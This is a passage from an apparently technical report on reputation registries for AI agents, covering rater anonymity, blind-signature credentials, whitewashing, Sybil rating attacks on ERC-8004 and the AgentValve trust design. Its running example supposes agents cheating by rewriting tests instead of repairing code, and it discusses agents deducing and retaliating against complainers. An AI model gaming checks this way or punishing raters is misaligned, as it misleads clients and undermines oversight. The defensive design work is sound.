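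Updates may also help reputations last. Cripps and colleagues conclude that for reputations to last, something must "continually replenish" clients' uncertainty about the seller. An update can do this, though the benefit shrinks if the owner times the update to exploit a high score.

Owners will report updates only if hiding them costs more than reporting them. Take an owner with d = 0.9, whose future honest jobs are worth 27 today. If the registry discovers one hidden update in ten and permanently bars the agent, hiding an update has an expected cost of 2.7, which is less than the profit from one honest job. The owner would report the update only if reporting cost less than 2.7, so a registry that cuts scores heavily after an update also needs a good way to detect unreported ones. It could repeat the same hidden tests regularly and look for sudden changes in the results.

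The owner may not know about a change either, for example if a model provider alters a model without renaming it. Ordinary ageing still gives clients some protection. Suppose an agent works at a steady rate and its success rate suddenly falls from 95 to 60 per cent. With a half-life of three days, its aged average falls to about 78 per cent after three days and 64 per cent after nine. Without ageing, if the agent had already worked for a year, its average would take another year to fall to 78 per cent.

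## Whether raters are anonymous or named

A reputation system depends on clients filing ratings, and a client may withhold a complaint if the rated agent will find out who made it. Hiding the rater's name makes complaining safer, but it also protects raters who lie. The table compares four settings that differ in who can link a rating to its rater.

| | Real name, public | Lasting pseudonym, public | Known only to the operator | Unlinkable even by the operator |
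|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candour | Low if the rated agent can hit back | Higher, unless the pseudonym gives away the job | High, if raters trust the operator | Highest, at least in theory |
| Retaliation | Easy | Possible against the pseudonym | Only by working out who complained | Only by working out who complained |
| Vote trading | Partners can check each other, but outsiders can see the pattern | The same | Partners cannot easily check, and the operator can see the pattern | Partners cannot easily check, but nobody can see the pattern |
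| Slander | The victim can answer the rater | The pseudonym can lose its standing | The operator can trace it | Nobody can trace it |
| Weighting or discarding a rater's reports | Anyone can do it | Anyone can, until the rater drops the pseudonym | Only the operator can | Not possible for individual raters |

Hiding raters' names makes it harder for agents to trade praise, for the same reason that a secret ballot makes it harder to buy votes. If ratings are named, two agents that promise to praise each other can check that the promise was kept. If the names are hidden, either one can accept the praise and give nothing back. This works only if raters cannot prove what they filed, so a registry should not send them a receipt that they could show to a partner.

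Slander is most tempting when one agent gains from another's loss. *Perceptions and Truth* (Naghizadeh and Liu, 2013) distinguishes absolute scores from relative ones, which are shares of a fixed total. Three agents of quality 0.8 would each have a relative score of one third. If one of them used false complaints to lower a rival's apparent quality to 0.5, its own share would rise to 38 per cent. EigenTrust's scores are relative, but absolute scores create much the same temptation when clients compare them before hiring.

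### How people rate when their names are hidden

Teng, Lauterbach and Adamic (2010), in *I rate you. You rate me. Should we do so publicly?*, studied ratings on Epinions, where people reviewed products and rated one another's reviews. They could hide their names when they rated a review. The 2.7 per cent of ratings that were anonymous averaged 3.84 out of 5, compared with 4.71 for named ones. The gap was nearly as large among the 7,484 users who had rated both ways (4.01 and 4.76), so little of it comes from harsher people hiding their names more often. But these users chose when to hide their names, and probably did so when they disliked a review, so the gap does not measure how much anonymity changes a rating.

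On Amazon, average ratings did not differ significantly between reviews under a lasting pen name (4.19 stars) and those under a real name (4.21). Teng and colleagues had expected anonymity to matter less there, because a product cannot rate its reviewer in return. Their data from CouchSurfing, where travellers stay with hosts, suggest that people adjust their ratings to what the person they are rating can see. The correlation between two users' ratings of each other was 0.73 for friendship, which both could see, and 0.39 for trust, which the site kept private. That gap may partly reflect the difference between friendship and trust, but on Epinions the same kind of correlation fell from 0.475 to 0.135 when the ratings were anonymous.

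*Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2019) compares public and private ratings of the same jobs in an online labour market. For ten months, employers gave each worker a public rating and a private one that neither the worker nor other employers could see. About 15 per cent said privately that they would probably or definitely not hire the worker again, but fewer than 4 per cent gave three stars or less in public. Among those who would definitely not rehire the worker, 28.4 per cent gave at least four public stars. The market already used sealed publication, so employers had no reason to fear a bad rating in return. They could still expect the worker to send angry messages or refuse to work for them again, and some did not want to harm the worker.

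In March 2015, the market started publishing an average of the private ratings. It updated a worker's average only after five new ratings, so the worker could not tell who had given which. The ratings stayed anonymous but now affected the worker's income. They rose at once by about 0.07 points on a ten-point scale relative to what the employers' written comments predicted, and the gap then grew by about 0.01 points a month. Anonymity may therefore stop raters from being lenient out of fear but not out of sympathy.

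Fewer studies vary anonymity alone. *Impact of Social Relationships on Peer Assessment in E-Learning* (2024) describes a study by Howard and colleagues in which anonymous students were five times more likely than named students to give critical feedback and four times more likely to justify their suggestions. The review also cites one study that found better feedback when reviewers were named, and another in which anonymous students considered the process less fair.

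*A Randomized Controlled Trial on Anonymizing Reviewers to Each Other in Peer Review Discussions* (Rastogi, Song and colleagues, 2024) randomly divided reviewers at an artificial intelligence conference into two groups of 289. Reviewers in one group could see who else was reviewing a paper, and those in the other could not. Reviewers wrote 0.53 discussion posts per paper when anonymous and 0.46 when named, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.051). Senior reviewers had more influence on decisions when names were visible, and politeness did not differ significantly. The papers' authors never learned the reviewers' names in either group, so the trial cannot show how fear of the people being rated affects ratings. It does give a registry a reason to hide reviewers' names from each other when they discuss a disputed rating.

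### True complaints and false ones

The running example, with 3 for an honest job, 2 extra for cheating and no more work after a bad rating, can show when anonymity strengthens deterrence. Suppose that clients report a share p of cheating and wrongly complain about a share f of honest jobs. An honest career is then worth V = 3/(1 − d(1 − f)), and cheating once raises the risk of losing it from f to p. Honesty pays if

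$$2\le d\,(p-f)\,V,\quad\text{that is, if}\quad d\ge\frac{2}{2+3p-5f}.$$

| | Cheating reported (p) | False complaints (f) | Lowest d at which honesty pays | Value of an honest career at d = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named raters | 50% | 0% | 0.57 | 30.0 |
| Anonymous raters, some slander | 80% | 10% | 0.51 | 15.8 |
| Anonymous raters, more slander | 80% | 20% | 0.59 | 10.7 |

The formula implies that anonymity improves deterrence only if p rises by more than five thirds of the rise in f. The second row meets this condition, but honest agents lose almost half the value of their careers. A milder punishment would reduce that loss. The percentages are invented, and a registry would need to check a sample of jobs itself to estimate the real percentages.

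Naming raters also allows their bias to be measured. The International Skating Union made judging anonymous after the 2002 Olympics and reversed this before the 2016–17 season. *home country preference analysis.ipynb* (2018), a published data analysis, could then use each judge's scores to measure how much judges favoured skaters from their own country. A registry needs the same kind of data to find out whether a client complains about every competitor or a judge overrates agents built on its own model.

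The operator can do this analysis without publishing the names. It can also give more weight to raters with a good reputation, as Lou and colleagues do in DRF. For most agent markets, this setting looks like the best of the four, provided the operator does not run agents of its own and can protect its data. Raters who doubt either condition have a reason to want a system in which the operator cannot identify them.

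### Working out a hidden rating

An agent may be able to identify a complainer even if the registry never shows a name. Suppose an agent has ten ratings that average 0.90, so they add up to 9. It does one more job, and its average falls to 0.818. Eleven ratings with that average still add up to 9, which means that the new rating was 0. The agent knows whose job it just did, so it knows who complained. In general, if the average of n ratings changes from A to B after one more, the new rating is

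$$(n+1)B-nA.$$

A more complicated formula offers no protection if the agent knows it. Cairn's ageing and shrinkage, for example, are published, so an agent can reverse them in the same way. The leak also helps vote traders, because an agent can check whether a partner gave the praise it promised.

Rounding hides a rating only if the rating moves the score by less than one rounding step. With two decimals, the average in the example falls from 0.90 to 0.82, so the new rating was at most 0.075. With one decimal, it falls from 0.9 to 0.8, which still shows that the rating was below 0.35. Rounding to one decimal works better for an agent with 100 ratings that average 0.90, because the displayed score stays at 0.9 after one complaint. The sixth complaint in a row lowers it to 0.8, which exposes the sixth client, since only a bad rating can lower the average. Rounding to one decimal also makes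 agents with averages of 0.86 and 0.94 look the same to clients.

Publishing ratings in batches of five hides each rater among four others. If a batch contains four perfect ratings and a 0, the agent's average goes from 0.90 to 0.867. The agent can work out that the five ratings add up to 4, but not who gave the 0. Filippas and colleagues point out that batching doesn't hide the raters' scores if all five are at the same end of the scale. It also fails if the agent's partners gave the other four ratings, because the agent can subtract those from the total.

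Batching ratings protects clients poorly against an agent that rarely cheats. If the agent cheated one of the five clients in a batch and served the others well, it can guess who complained. Batching also delays ratings, so up to four are missing from the score at any time. Like any delay of four jobs, this can raise the threshold for honesty from 0.40 to 0.83.

The registry can also add a random error to the published average. With eleven ratings, changing one from 1 (praise) to 0 (a complaint) lowers the average by 1/11, or 0.091. Suppose the registry draws errors with an average size of 0.091 from a Laplace distribution, which peaks at zero and falls off exponentially on both sides. Any published figure is then at most e ≈ 2.72 times as likely after a complaint as after praise. An agent that put the chance of a complaint at 10 per cent before seeing the figure can raise its estimate to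 at most 23 per cent.

| How the registry publishes the new average | What the agent can conclude about the last client | What clients lose |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly and at once | The rating was 0 | Nothing |
| Rounded to two decimals | At most 0.075 | Up to 0.005 |
| Rounded to one decimal | Less than 0.35 | Up to 0.05 |
| In batches of five | One of five clients probably complained | Up to four recent ratings |
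| With random error | A complaint is at most 23 per cent likely, if 10 per cent before | 0.091 on average |

An error of 0.091 is very large for an agent with eleven ratings. For an agent with 100 ratings, the same protection needs an average error of only 0.01. These figures cover a single publication, but each rating also affects later averages. If the registry draws a new error for every update, ten updates give the agent ten clues about the same rating, and the factor of e can grow to e¹⁰, or about 22,000. The registry must also store each published figure, because an agent that got a new error with every request could average the errors away.

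Combining random errors with batches solves the problem of repeated clues. The registry adds a random error with an average size of 1 to each batch's total, once, and calculates all later scores from these altered totals, so each rating affects only one altered total. After 100 ratings in 20 batches, the added errors contribute a standard deviation of about 0.063 to the average. This is about twice the ordinary sampling error of 0.03 for an agent that succeeds nine times in ten, so strong protection still makes scores much less accurate.

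### Recognising a rater from the text

A written reason can identify a rater even if the score does not. Chard and colleagues let anyone read Cairn's ratings without logging in, and a rating can include a description of the task, a rationale and measurements. Their example of a rationale mentions about 18,000 tokens (the word fragments a model processes) where about 10,000 would be normal. An agent that logs its token use could look for the job with that number, or search the rationales for the wording of a particular client's request. The time the rating was filed narrows the choice further, as does the job's price if the score gives large jobs more weight.

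Writing style can also help identify a rater. Margalit and colleagues note that judges may recognise their own answers by style even without names, and a rated agent might recognise a client in the same way. If hundreds of clients use the same language model to write their ratings, the style probably reveals the model but not the client. A registry could have one model rewrite every reason, but the rewritten text would still contain any task details it needed to make sense, and those could identify the client.

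The safer solution is to publish only a category, such as "changed the tests", and keep the full reason for reviewers. Clients then cannot check the evidence, and the rated agent has less information for fixing a fault or disputing the rating. Cairn also has a model summarise an agent's ratings once there are at least three. A summary of many ratings could hide individual clients, but Cairn's summaries cite the original ratings, which readers can retrieve.

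### One anonymous rating per job

If the operator cannot link a rating to a rater, it needs another way to stop people from rating agents they never hired or rating the same job twice. A credential based on a blind signature can do this. The registry signs a number without seeing it, and the signature later proves that the rater completed a job, but not which one.

1. After a completed job, the client's software draws a long random serial number and disguises it with a second random number.
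2. The client sends the disguised number to the registry with proof of the job. The registry checks that nobody has claimed a credential for this job, marks it as claimed, and signs.
3. The client removes the disguise. It now has the registry's valid signature on a serial number that the registry has never seen.
4. Later, over a connection that does not reveal its identity, the client sends the rating with the serial number and the signature.
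5. The registry checks the signature, makes sure that nobody has used the serial number before, and accepts the rating.

This example shows how the disguise works, using small numbers and keeping only the remainder after division by 33. The registry signs a number by raising it to a secret power, here the 7th, and anyone can check a signature by raising it to the 3rd power, which gives back the original number. Let the serial number be 5 and the disguise 2. The client calculates 5 × 2³ = 40 and sends the remainder, 7. The registry signs this by calculating 7⁷, which leaves 28. The client divides 28 by 2 and gets 14, which is the signature on 5 because 14³ leaves 5. The registry saw only the number 7, which other serial numbers could also have produced with a different disguise. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long so that nobody can work out the secret power.

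The registry needs a separate signing key for each rated agent, or a client could earn a credential on a cheap job and use it to rate a different agent. The registry must also publish the list of keys. Otherwise a dishonest operator could sign one client's credential with a unique key and recognise that client's rating later.

The credential limits a rater to one false complaint per completed job. Partners can still get credentials by paying each other for imaginary work, and a client can sell an unused credential to the rated agent, which can then use it to praise itself. If the registry publishes serial numbers, a rater that keeps its own can prove which rating it filed, so vote trading remains possible. If an agent had only one client in a given week, the credential does not hide who rated it, and the change in the agent's average still reveals the rating.

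If the operator discovers that a competitor filed 40 false complaints, anonymity also prevents it from finding and deleting them. The operator can recover part of this ability by using different keys for large and small jobs, or for raters built on different model families. Separate keys for model families would let it treat copies of one model as a single coalition. But every such division leaves each rater a smaller group to hide in.

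### Language models as named and anonymous raters

The closest experiments with language models concern votes, not ratings of a partner. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026) tests models including GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 in group decisions, such as which fruit to display in a room. The instructions for named and secret ballots differ only in one sentence, which says whether the other members can see each agent's vote. This isolates the voter's anonymity well, but the votes don't affect anyone's reputation in the group.

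*Beyond the Strongest LLM* (2025) had models vote on answers to difficult science questions. When the models were told who wrote each answer, three of them voted for themselves more often, and GPT-5's rate of self-voting rose from 81.0 to 88.4 per cent. This may be because the models knew which answer was their own, so the result is weak evidence about how raters behave when they have to sign a complaint. Letting the models see earlier votes led to herding, and the first answer to receive a vote won in 67.8 per cent of cases, up from 54.1.

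Nobody seems to have tested yet whether a language model rates a partner more generously when that partner will see the model's name. If models behave like the people on Epinions and Amazon, they will be more generous only when the partner can respond. They may also react less than people do, since Jung and colleagues found that telling models their choices would be recorded changed their behaviour only slightly. It is also unclear whether models that compete for work would file more false complaints if the operator could not trace them, or whether rated agents would use changes in their scores to find and punish a complainer.

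A test of the first question could give a model the same job log twice and change only the sentence about who will see the model's name. The test should separately vary whether the rating affects the partner's income. In the labour market, ratings rose when they began to affect workers' income, even though employers' names stayed hidden. If both conditions changed at once, a rise caused by sympathy could be mistaken for one caused by fear of being named.

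## What identity a reputation belongs to

A bad rating deters cheating only if it stays with whoever decided to cheat. For AI agents, this depends on what the registry attaches the record to.

### Instance, model version, account or owner

A record can belong to one running copy of an agent (an instance), to the model version it uses, to the account under which it finds work, or to the person or company that owns it.

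| The record belongs to | How a cheat escapes it | What a new agent inherits |
|---|---|---|
| An instance | The owner restarts the agent | Nothing |
| A model version | The owner switches to another model | The ratings of every other agent on that model |
| An account | The owner opens a new one | The account's old ratings, if it is bought or gets a new model |
| The owner | The owner acts through another person or company | The ratings of the owner's other agents |

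Suppose again that an agent rewrites a test instead of repairing a program. If the model tends to do this under any instructions, clients of every agent that uses it can learn of the risk from a record of the model version. But if the owner told the agent to finish as cheaply as possible, the harm from a bad record of the model version falls mostly on other owners who use the model. A record of the owner is therefore the best deterrent, though a client who wants to predict the next result also needs to know the account and the model.

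A registry can store all three with each rating, and could then use the owner's record to adjust the two imaginary ratings in the Beta score. If the owner's other agents have succeeded on 20 per cent of their jobs, the two ratings could average 0.2, so that a new account starts at 0.2 instead of 0.5. The owner would then gain nothing by opening another account. A poor agent from a good owner would still start with a high score, but its own ratings would soon outweigh the two imaginary ones.

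The registry first has to identify the owner, and it may not be able to do this from the account that registered the agent. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines who received new identities in the ERC-8004 agent registry. An account associated with the platform Nookplot received 6,975 identities and passed 6,909 of them on to different addresses. Grouping agents by the account that registered them would treat all of these recipients as one owner. Another project, Olas, kept 605 identities, each for a separate service, in one shared contract.

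Ford and Strauss (2008) argue that online accountability usually fails because people can discard their identities, not because those identities are anonymous. They propose gatherings at which each real person receives one online persona. The persona could stay anonymous, like the credentials for raters, and all of a person's agents could share one record.

### Selling a well-rated identity

ERC-8004 makes each identity a token that its owner can sell. A sale clears the agent's payment address, but the ratings are tied to the identity's number, so they pass to the buyer. In the proposal's public discussion, *ERC-8004*, a developer objected that an agent might not produce the same results after it is sold.

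The score's formula affects who will pay most for a good name. Suppose an honest buyer has a discount factor of 0.9, and newcomers earn only half the usual profit of 3 on their first ten jobs. An established name earns this buyer an extra 1.5 on each of those jobs, which is worth 9.8 today. If one bad rating ends a career, a cheat can make only 5 from the name, so the honest buyer outbids it. But under Cairn's formula, an agent with 100 perfect ratings can cheat 23 times before its score falls below 0.8. Those jobs are worth about 46 today to an owner whose agent cannot do honest work and has no other way to find clients. Owners of bad agents therefore tend to outbid honest buyers for good names when the formula leaves room for reputation milking.

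Letting owners sell an identity along with its reputation also has an advantage. An owner who plans to quit normally has no reason to do the last job honestly, but the chance to sell gives them a reason to keep the record clean.

It is unclear how often owners sell a name for the value of its ratings. In *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum*, Liu (2026) counted 1,961 transfers involving 1,816 of the registry's first 10,000 agents. More than four fifths of the transfers took place within about a day and a half of the first registration, when there was hardly any reputation to buy. Many probably came from platforms handing out identities, as Nookplot did.

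A registry could forbid transfers by tying each identity to one wallet, as RNWY's vendor page *ERC-8004* advertises, but an owner could still sell the wallet's secret key or the company that holds it. It is probably better to allow sales, show clients the date of the last one, and give less weight to ratings from before it, as a registry would after a change of model.

### What it costs to come back

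Whitewashing, or returning under a new name, changes the basic calculation of when honesty pays. Suppose that the agent in the running example, which earns 3 per honest job and 2 extra by cheating, can return after a bad rating before its next job at a cost of F, and that clients treat the new name like any other. Cheating still brings 2 today, but all it costs is F one job later. Honesty pays if

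$$dF\ge 2.$$

| Discount factor d | Lowest F that deters cheating | Value of an honest career when F is due |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 6.67 | 4.29 |
| 0.4 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| 0.5 | 4.00 | 6.00 |
| 0.9 | 2.22 | 30.00 |

An agent with d = 0.3 would quit rather than pay 6.67 for a career worth 4.29, so no fee can deter it. Deterrence still requires d to be above the old threshold of 0.4, and F must also be high enough.

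The necessary fee rises quickly when ratings are missing or late. At d = 0.9, it doubles to 4.44 if clients report half of all cheating and reaches 22 if they report one case in ten. At d = 0.99, the fee rises from 2.02 to about 21 if the agent can finish ten jobs before its first bad rating appears.

A moderate fee to return after a complaint harms honest agents that receive unfair ratings less than a permanent ban does. If clients report every cheat but also complain about one honest job in ten, a fee of 2.47 deters an agent with d = 0.9 from cheating. An honest agent pays the fee about once every ten jobs, and its career is worth 27.8, compared with 15.8 if the first complaint ended it. But an agent that cannot do the work can also pay to return.

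### Why cheap names make newcomers suspect

When a registry charges nothing for a new identity, clients can still discourage agents from switching identities by treating newcomers badly. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) analysed a large population of players who meet at random, live for a limited time and can change their names. It found that much cooperation can survive through a convention in which newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment from players with good reputations.

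A known cheat can always return as a newcomer, so clients cannot treat it any worse than they treat newcomers. They can therefore punish cheating only by treating newcomers worse than established agents. Honest newcomers get this worse treatment too, because clients cannot tell them apart from returning cheats.

Friedman and Resnick prove that, as long as players occasionally make mistakes, no equilibrium sustains significantly more cooperation than the convention of paying dues. A society that welcomes newcomers has to make names costly or hard to replace. *Cheap Pseudonyms*, a set of slides on the paper, lists paying for identifiers and committing to one identifier as remedies.

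Dues can also fail if they only lower a newcomer's pay. Suppose that newcomers earn 1 less than usual on each of their first four jobs. An agent that cheats on every job, each time under a new name, then earns 4 per job: 2 for the work and 2 for cheating. An established honest agent earns only 3, so even established agents would do better to start cheating.

The gain from cheating has to shrink too. If a newcomer's first two jobs are a third of the usual size, a serial cheat earns only 1.67 per job. An agent with d = 0.9 then stays honest during and after this probation. The probation costs an honest newcomer 3.8 in lost profit, more than the 2.22 cost of a fee, but it requires no money in advance.

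| Way in | What a serial cheat pays | What an honest newcomer pays | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry fee | A fee for every new name | One fee | Does not deter an agent that is about to retire |
| Deposit | A lost deposit for every upheld complaint | The use of its money while the registry holds it | Somebody has to decide which complaints are true |
| Probation | Small jobs under every new name | Small jobs once | Clients with large jobs cannot hire good newcomers |
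| Vouching | The trouble of finding a new sponsor each time | The trouble of finding one | Favours agents with contacts, and sponsors can collude |

A deposit can deter an agent even on its last job, when a fee for a new name cannot, because the agent no longer needs a new name but can still lose its deposit. In the example, a deposit of 2.22 deters an agent with d = 0.9 on its last job, which ratings alone cannot do. Waiting to get the deposit back costs the owner the equivalent of about 0.22 per job.

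With vouching, an established agent supports a newcomer and loses something if the newcomer cheats. The sponsor often has more information about the newcomer than the registry does, perhaps because it has tested the newcomer's work. The registry has to limit how much support each agent can give, or one dishonest agent with a good reputation could sponsor hundreds of other cheats.

### Why equal treatment cannot stop Sybil identities

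A whitewasher uses its identities one after another, while an agent running a Sybil attack uses many at the same time and has them praise one another. With twenty Sybil identities, an agent gets twenty perfect ratings and a score of 0.895 under Cairn's formula without doing any real jobs.

A better formula for combining ratings cannot by itself solve the problem of Sybil identities. Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof Reputation Mechanisms*, proved that no useful score can withstand Sybil identities if it depends only on the pattern of who rated whom and how. With such a score, swapping the names of two identities would swap their scores.

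An attacker creates one fake identity for every real one in the market, then has the fakes rate one another exactly as the real agents did. Each fake now has the same position in the pattern of ratings as its original. The copy of the top-rated agent must therefore get the same score as the real one, and a client who sees only the pattern cannot tell them apart.

The score therefore has to treat some identities differently from the start. Cheng and Friedman showed that a score can resist Sybil identities if it measures trust along paths from a chosen starting point, because fake identities that no real participant trusts receive no score. EigenTrust uses a few trusted agents in a similar way.

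### How ERC-8004 records agents and ratings

ERC-8004 leaves this choice to its users. Its design has three registries on each blockchain. The Identity Registry gives an agent a number and a link to a file that describes its services. The Reputation Registry stores ratings, and the Validation Registry is for independent checks of an agent's work. Xiong and colleagues found no working Validation Registry on the main networks they studied.

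The rules for ratings have become looser since the first proposal. In the August 2025 draft of *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025), an agent that accepted a task also authorised the client to rate it. This linked each rating to a task but let the agent choose its raters. In the deployed version, any address can rate an agent except those belonging to the agent's owner or an authorised operator. The rater doesn't have to prove that it hired the agent. It gives a number between −10³⁸ and 10³⁸ and up to two labels describing what the number measures. The rater can revoke a rating, but the record stays visible.

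The registry can return the average of an agent's ratings, but the caller must list the raters to include. The specification warns that an average over all raters is vulnerable to Sybil attacks, and it leaves the filtering to outside services. An owner can get around the ban on self-rating by sending a little money to a new wallet and rating the agent from there.

### Ratings on three blockchains

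Xiong and colleagues collected every registration and rating on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base from the registry's launch in early 2026 to 13 May 2026. The data included over 150,000 ratings.

| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid description and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
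| Raters | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Raters flagged as Sybil identities | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from flagged raters | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing these | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of lifting an agent's average past 90 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

The ratings would be hard to use even if every rater were honest, because they are on different scales. Half of the values labelled "review" on Ethereum lie between 4 and 86, apparently because some raters scored out of 5 and others out of 100. On Base, raters used the same field for revenue, with values up to almost 5,000.

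One extreme number can also overturn a long record. The agent with the most ratings had 1,552, with an average of 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would reduce this to zero. Limiting ratings to the range from 0 to 100 would prevent that, but cheap praise would still work. For an agent with n ratings and an average of m, the number of perfect ratings needed to reach 90 is

$$k=n\,\frac{90-m}{10},$$

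rounded up. An agent with four ratings that average 85 needs two. The median agent on each chain needed only one, which is why the costs in the table are so low.

There is also little sign that raters had hired the agents. Between 98.7 and 100 per cent of ratings came without a payment record or a link to a task. Xiong and colleagues found that only 6.2 per cent of raters on Base had ever sent anyone the kind of digital-dollar transfer that x402 payments rely on. The others could have paid in another way or used a free service, but that seems unlikely for more than nine raters in ten.

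To argue that an attack would be worthwhile, the study compares its cost with the payments agents had received. Among agents on Base with attributable payments, the median total was $0.70, or 259 times the cost of manipulating a score. Past payments are a weak measure of the motive to cheat, which depends on the extra income a better score would bring. The study does not establish whether clients used these scores to choose agents, or whether anyone lost money because of them.

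### How sure the Sybil count is

Xiong and colleagues flagged raters by tracing who first funded their wallets. A new wallet needs a small amount of the blockchain's currency before it can file a rating, and the blockchain shows who sent that currency. If the first payments to two raters led back to the same wallet, directly or through a chain of other wallets, the researchers put the raters in one group. They also linked groups across the three chains and did not count smart contracts as funders.

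A shared funder does not prove that raters have the same owner. Strangers can share a first funder if they withdraw money from the same exchange or use a platform that pays their starting costs. The study does not discuss exchanges, so the percentages may include some independent raters. The method can also miss Sybil identities, since an owner could fund each wallet from a different source.

The behaviour of the largest groups makes coordination much more certain. On BSC, one wallet had funded 20 raters that filed 21,863 ratings, about three quarters of the chain's total, and 73 per cent of these were scores of 70. The result for BSC therefore hardly depends on doubtful cases. On Base, one operator had funded 80 wallets through a contract, so the main count would not have linked them by funding. Each wallet gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the wallets were never active again.

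Liu checks Ethereum separately, without relying on funding. A single address had filed 645 of the 980 ratings of the first 10,000 agents, or 65.8 per cent.

It is less certain that all this activity was meant to deceive. Where an agent had both flagged and unflagged ratings, the flagged ones raised its average by a median of 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9.1 on BSC and 0.2 on Base. On Ethereum, 81 per cent of the rated agents that declared a service had flagged ratings, a far higher share than among other agents. That pattern looks like paid or self-made praise. On Base, nearly all rated agents had flagged ratings, including 98.5 per cent of those without a link to a description. Some of these ratings may come from automatic services that score every agent they find, but such ratings are no better evidence that an agent completed a job.

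The registries on different blockchains also do not share records, so an agent with a bad record on one chain can start again on another. Among the 159 agents rated on both BSC and Base, scores on the two chains had almost no correlation (0.05). *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, a proposal for linking an agent's identities, would keep penalties in force after the owner removed a link, but would count good ratings only while the link existed. An owner could still avoid the penalties by never linking the identities.

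*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) cites a registry tracker showing that the number of registered identities had passed 550,000 by October 2026. This is more than three times the May total for the three chains, though the tracker may cover more chains. The tracker counts only registrations, so it does not show whether the ratings have improved.

### Repairs to the registry

Xiong and colleagues recommend a standard test of whether an agent is active, and a list that fixes the scale of each label. They would replace the plain average with a median or trimmed mean and limit how much one rater can contribute, since one rater on Base had rated the same agent 1,181 times. Each rating should refer to a payment or task that the registry can verify. Influencing a score should cost more when more money depends on it. For example, raters could post a deposit that they lose after a successful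 dispute. The registry should also group raters by funding or confirmed identity, and cap each group's influence.

The median helps only if new identities are expensive. To control the median of the agent with 1,552 ratings, an attacker needs slightly more than 1,552 fake ratings. At the median price per rating, these would cost about $4 on Base and $85 on Ethereum, not counting the work of setting up the wallets.

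Verified payments would improve on the current payment field, which accepts any claim. On Base, 92.6 per cent of the ratings that used the field came from flagged raters, the same share as among ratings without any evidence. But verifying payments would not stop one owner's wallets from paying each other.

Grouping raters by who funded their wallets would probably catch many of the current groups, because they had little reason to hide. Once the rule is public, owners can fund their wallets separately, while honest raters who funded theirs from the same exchange might have to share a single cap. Requiring a deposit or a confirmed identity is harder to avoid, but it also makes it harder for honest clients to file ratings.

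### AgentValve and a limit on losses

AgentValve, which Zhang and colleagues presented in October 2026, limits how much money honest clients can have at risk with all Sybil identities combined, without trying to detect which identities are Sybils.

Every agent can extend a limited amount of trust to another, measured in money. A client can pay a provider only if enough unused trust leads from the client to the provider, directly or through intermediaries. The payment reserves that trust along the path. If the client is satisfied, the reserved trust becomes available again, and the client extends new trust to the provider equal to the payment. If the client complains, the reserved trust is permanently lost. If the client does not respond by a deadline, the system releases the reserved trust and adds none.

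Suppose two honest agents each extend $10 of trust to a cheat. Every path from an honest client to the cheat's identities must use one of these two links, so at most $20 can be at risk at any moment. The cheat can create 10,000 more identities that trust one another without limit, but the links from the honest side still carry only $20. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, the amount at risk stayed at the limit with up to 10,000 added identities, whereas under two simple global scores it grew in proportion to the number of identities added. These results confirm that the program follows the design, but they don't show how real cheats would respond.

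AgentValve avoids the problem of equal treatment by having a few identities, which its designers assume to be honest, give newcomers their first trust. A new provider pays a nonrefundable fee and receives an equal amount of trust. If it joins only to cheat and its clients complain, it can take no more than it paid.

The design also limits reputation milking. An agent that joins with a $5 fee and does 20 honest $5 jobs for different clients earns $100 of new trust. It could then cheat clients out of about $105, but a client could not send it $500 through AgentValve. Under an ordinary score, the same 20 jobs might be enough to win a $500 job.

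Zhang and colleagues acknowledge several limits. The bound applies to the money at risk at one moment, not to all losses over time. If a client does not notice a rewritten test before the deadline, the cheat effectively regains its trust and can use it again. Malicious buyers can attack honest agents by complaining about good work. If a path can have ten links, every dollar that such buyers pay to honest agents can destroy up to nine dollars of trust between honest agents. Malicious buyers can also repeatedly reserve trust until the deadline and then release it, which blocks other clients at little cost.

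Honest clients may not find a path. Zhang and colleagues built a trust network of 1,055 participants from Ethereum transactions between January and August 2026 and tried 100 payments. Even with up to ten links per path and eight paths per payment, AgentValve could admit only half of them, and 44 would have failed under any path limits. In artificial networks where every agent had six links, nearly all payments succeeded when each could use at least two paths. AgentValve may therefore work much better in a mature market, but a new market needs protection from cheap identities just as much. Admitting a common payment would cost about $0.04 to $0.21 on Ethereum, which is acceptable for a $500 repair but not for a data request worth a few cents.

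If owners could sell their AgentValve identities, a cheat could buy an honest agent and all the trust others had placed in it. The limit on losses would still hold, but it would rise by the amount of that trust, even though no client had chosen to trust the new owner.

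## How the choices interact and how to test a design

A registry can pick a sensible value for every setting and still end up with a poor mechanism, because one setting often changes the effect of another. Suppose ratings appear three days after the job and lose half their weight every three days, counted from the job. Every rating, good or bad, then appears at half weight. Under Cairn's formula, an agent that does one perfect job a day therefore never scores above 0.62, compared with 0.72 without the delay. Counting age from publication would restore the full weight, but it would treat three-day-old evidence as new. If age is counted from the job, the half-life has to be at least 6.6 times the delay, or about 20 days here, to keep the weight lost before publication under 10 per cent.

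Fast forgetting also works badly with a hard pass mark. Suppose clients hire any agent that scores at least 0.45, so newcomers qualify, even after one complaint. A new agent that always cheats stops getting work, and therefore ratings, after its second complaint. With a three-day half-life, those complaints fade enough for it to qualify again after about two and a half days. From then on it can cheat one client every 2.7 days, and a client who checks only the pass mark cannot tell it from a newcomer. Chard and colleagues saw a similar cycle in their simulation. A half-life of 30 days would lengthen the interval to 27 days, but the cycle would continue.

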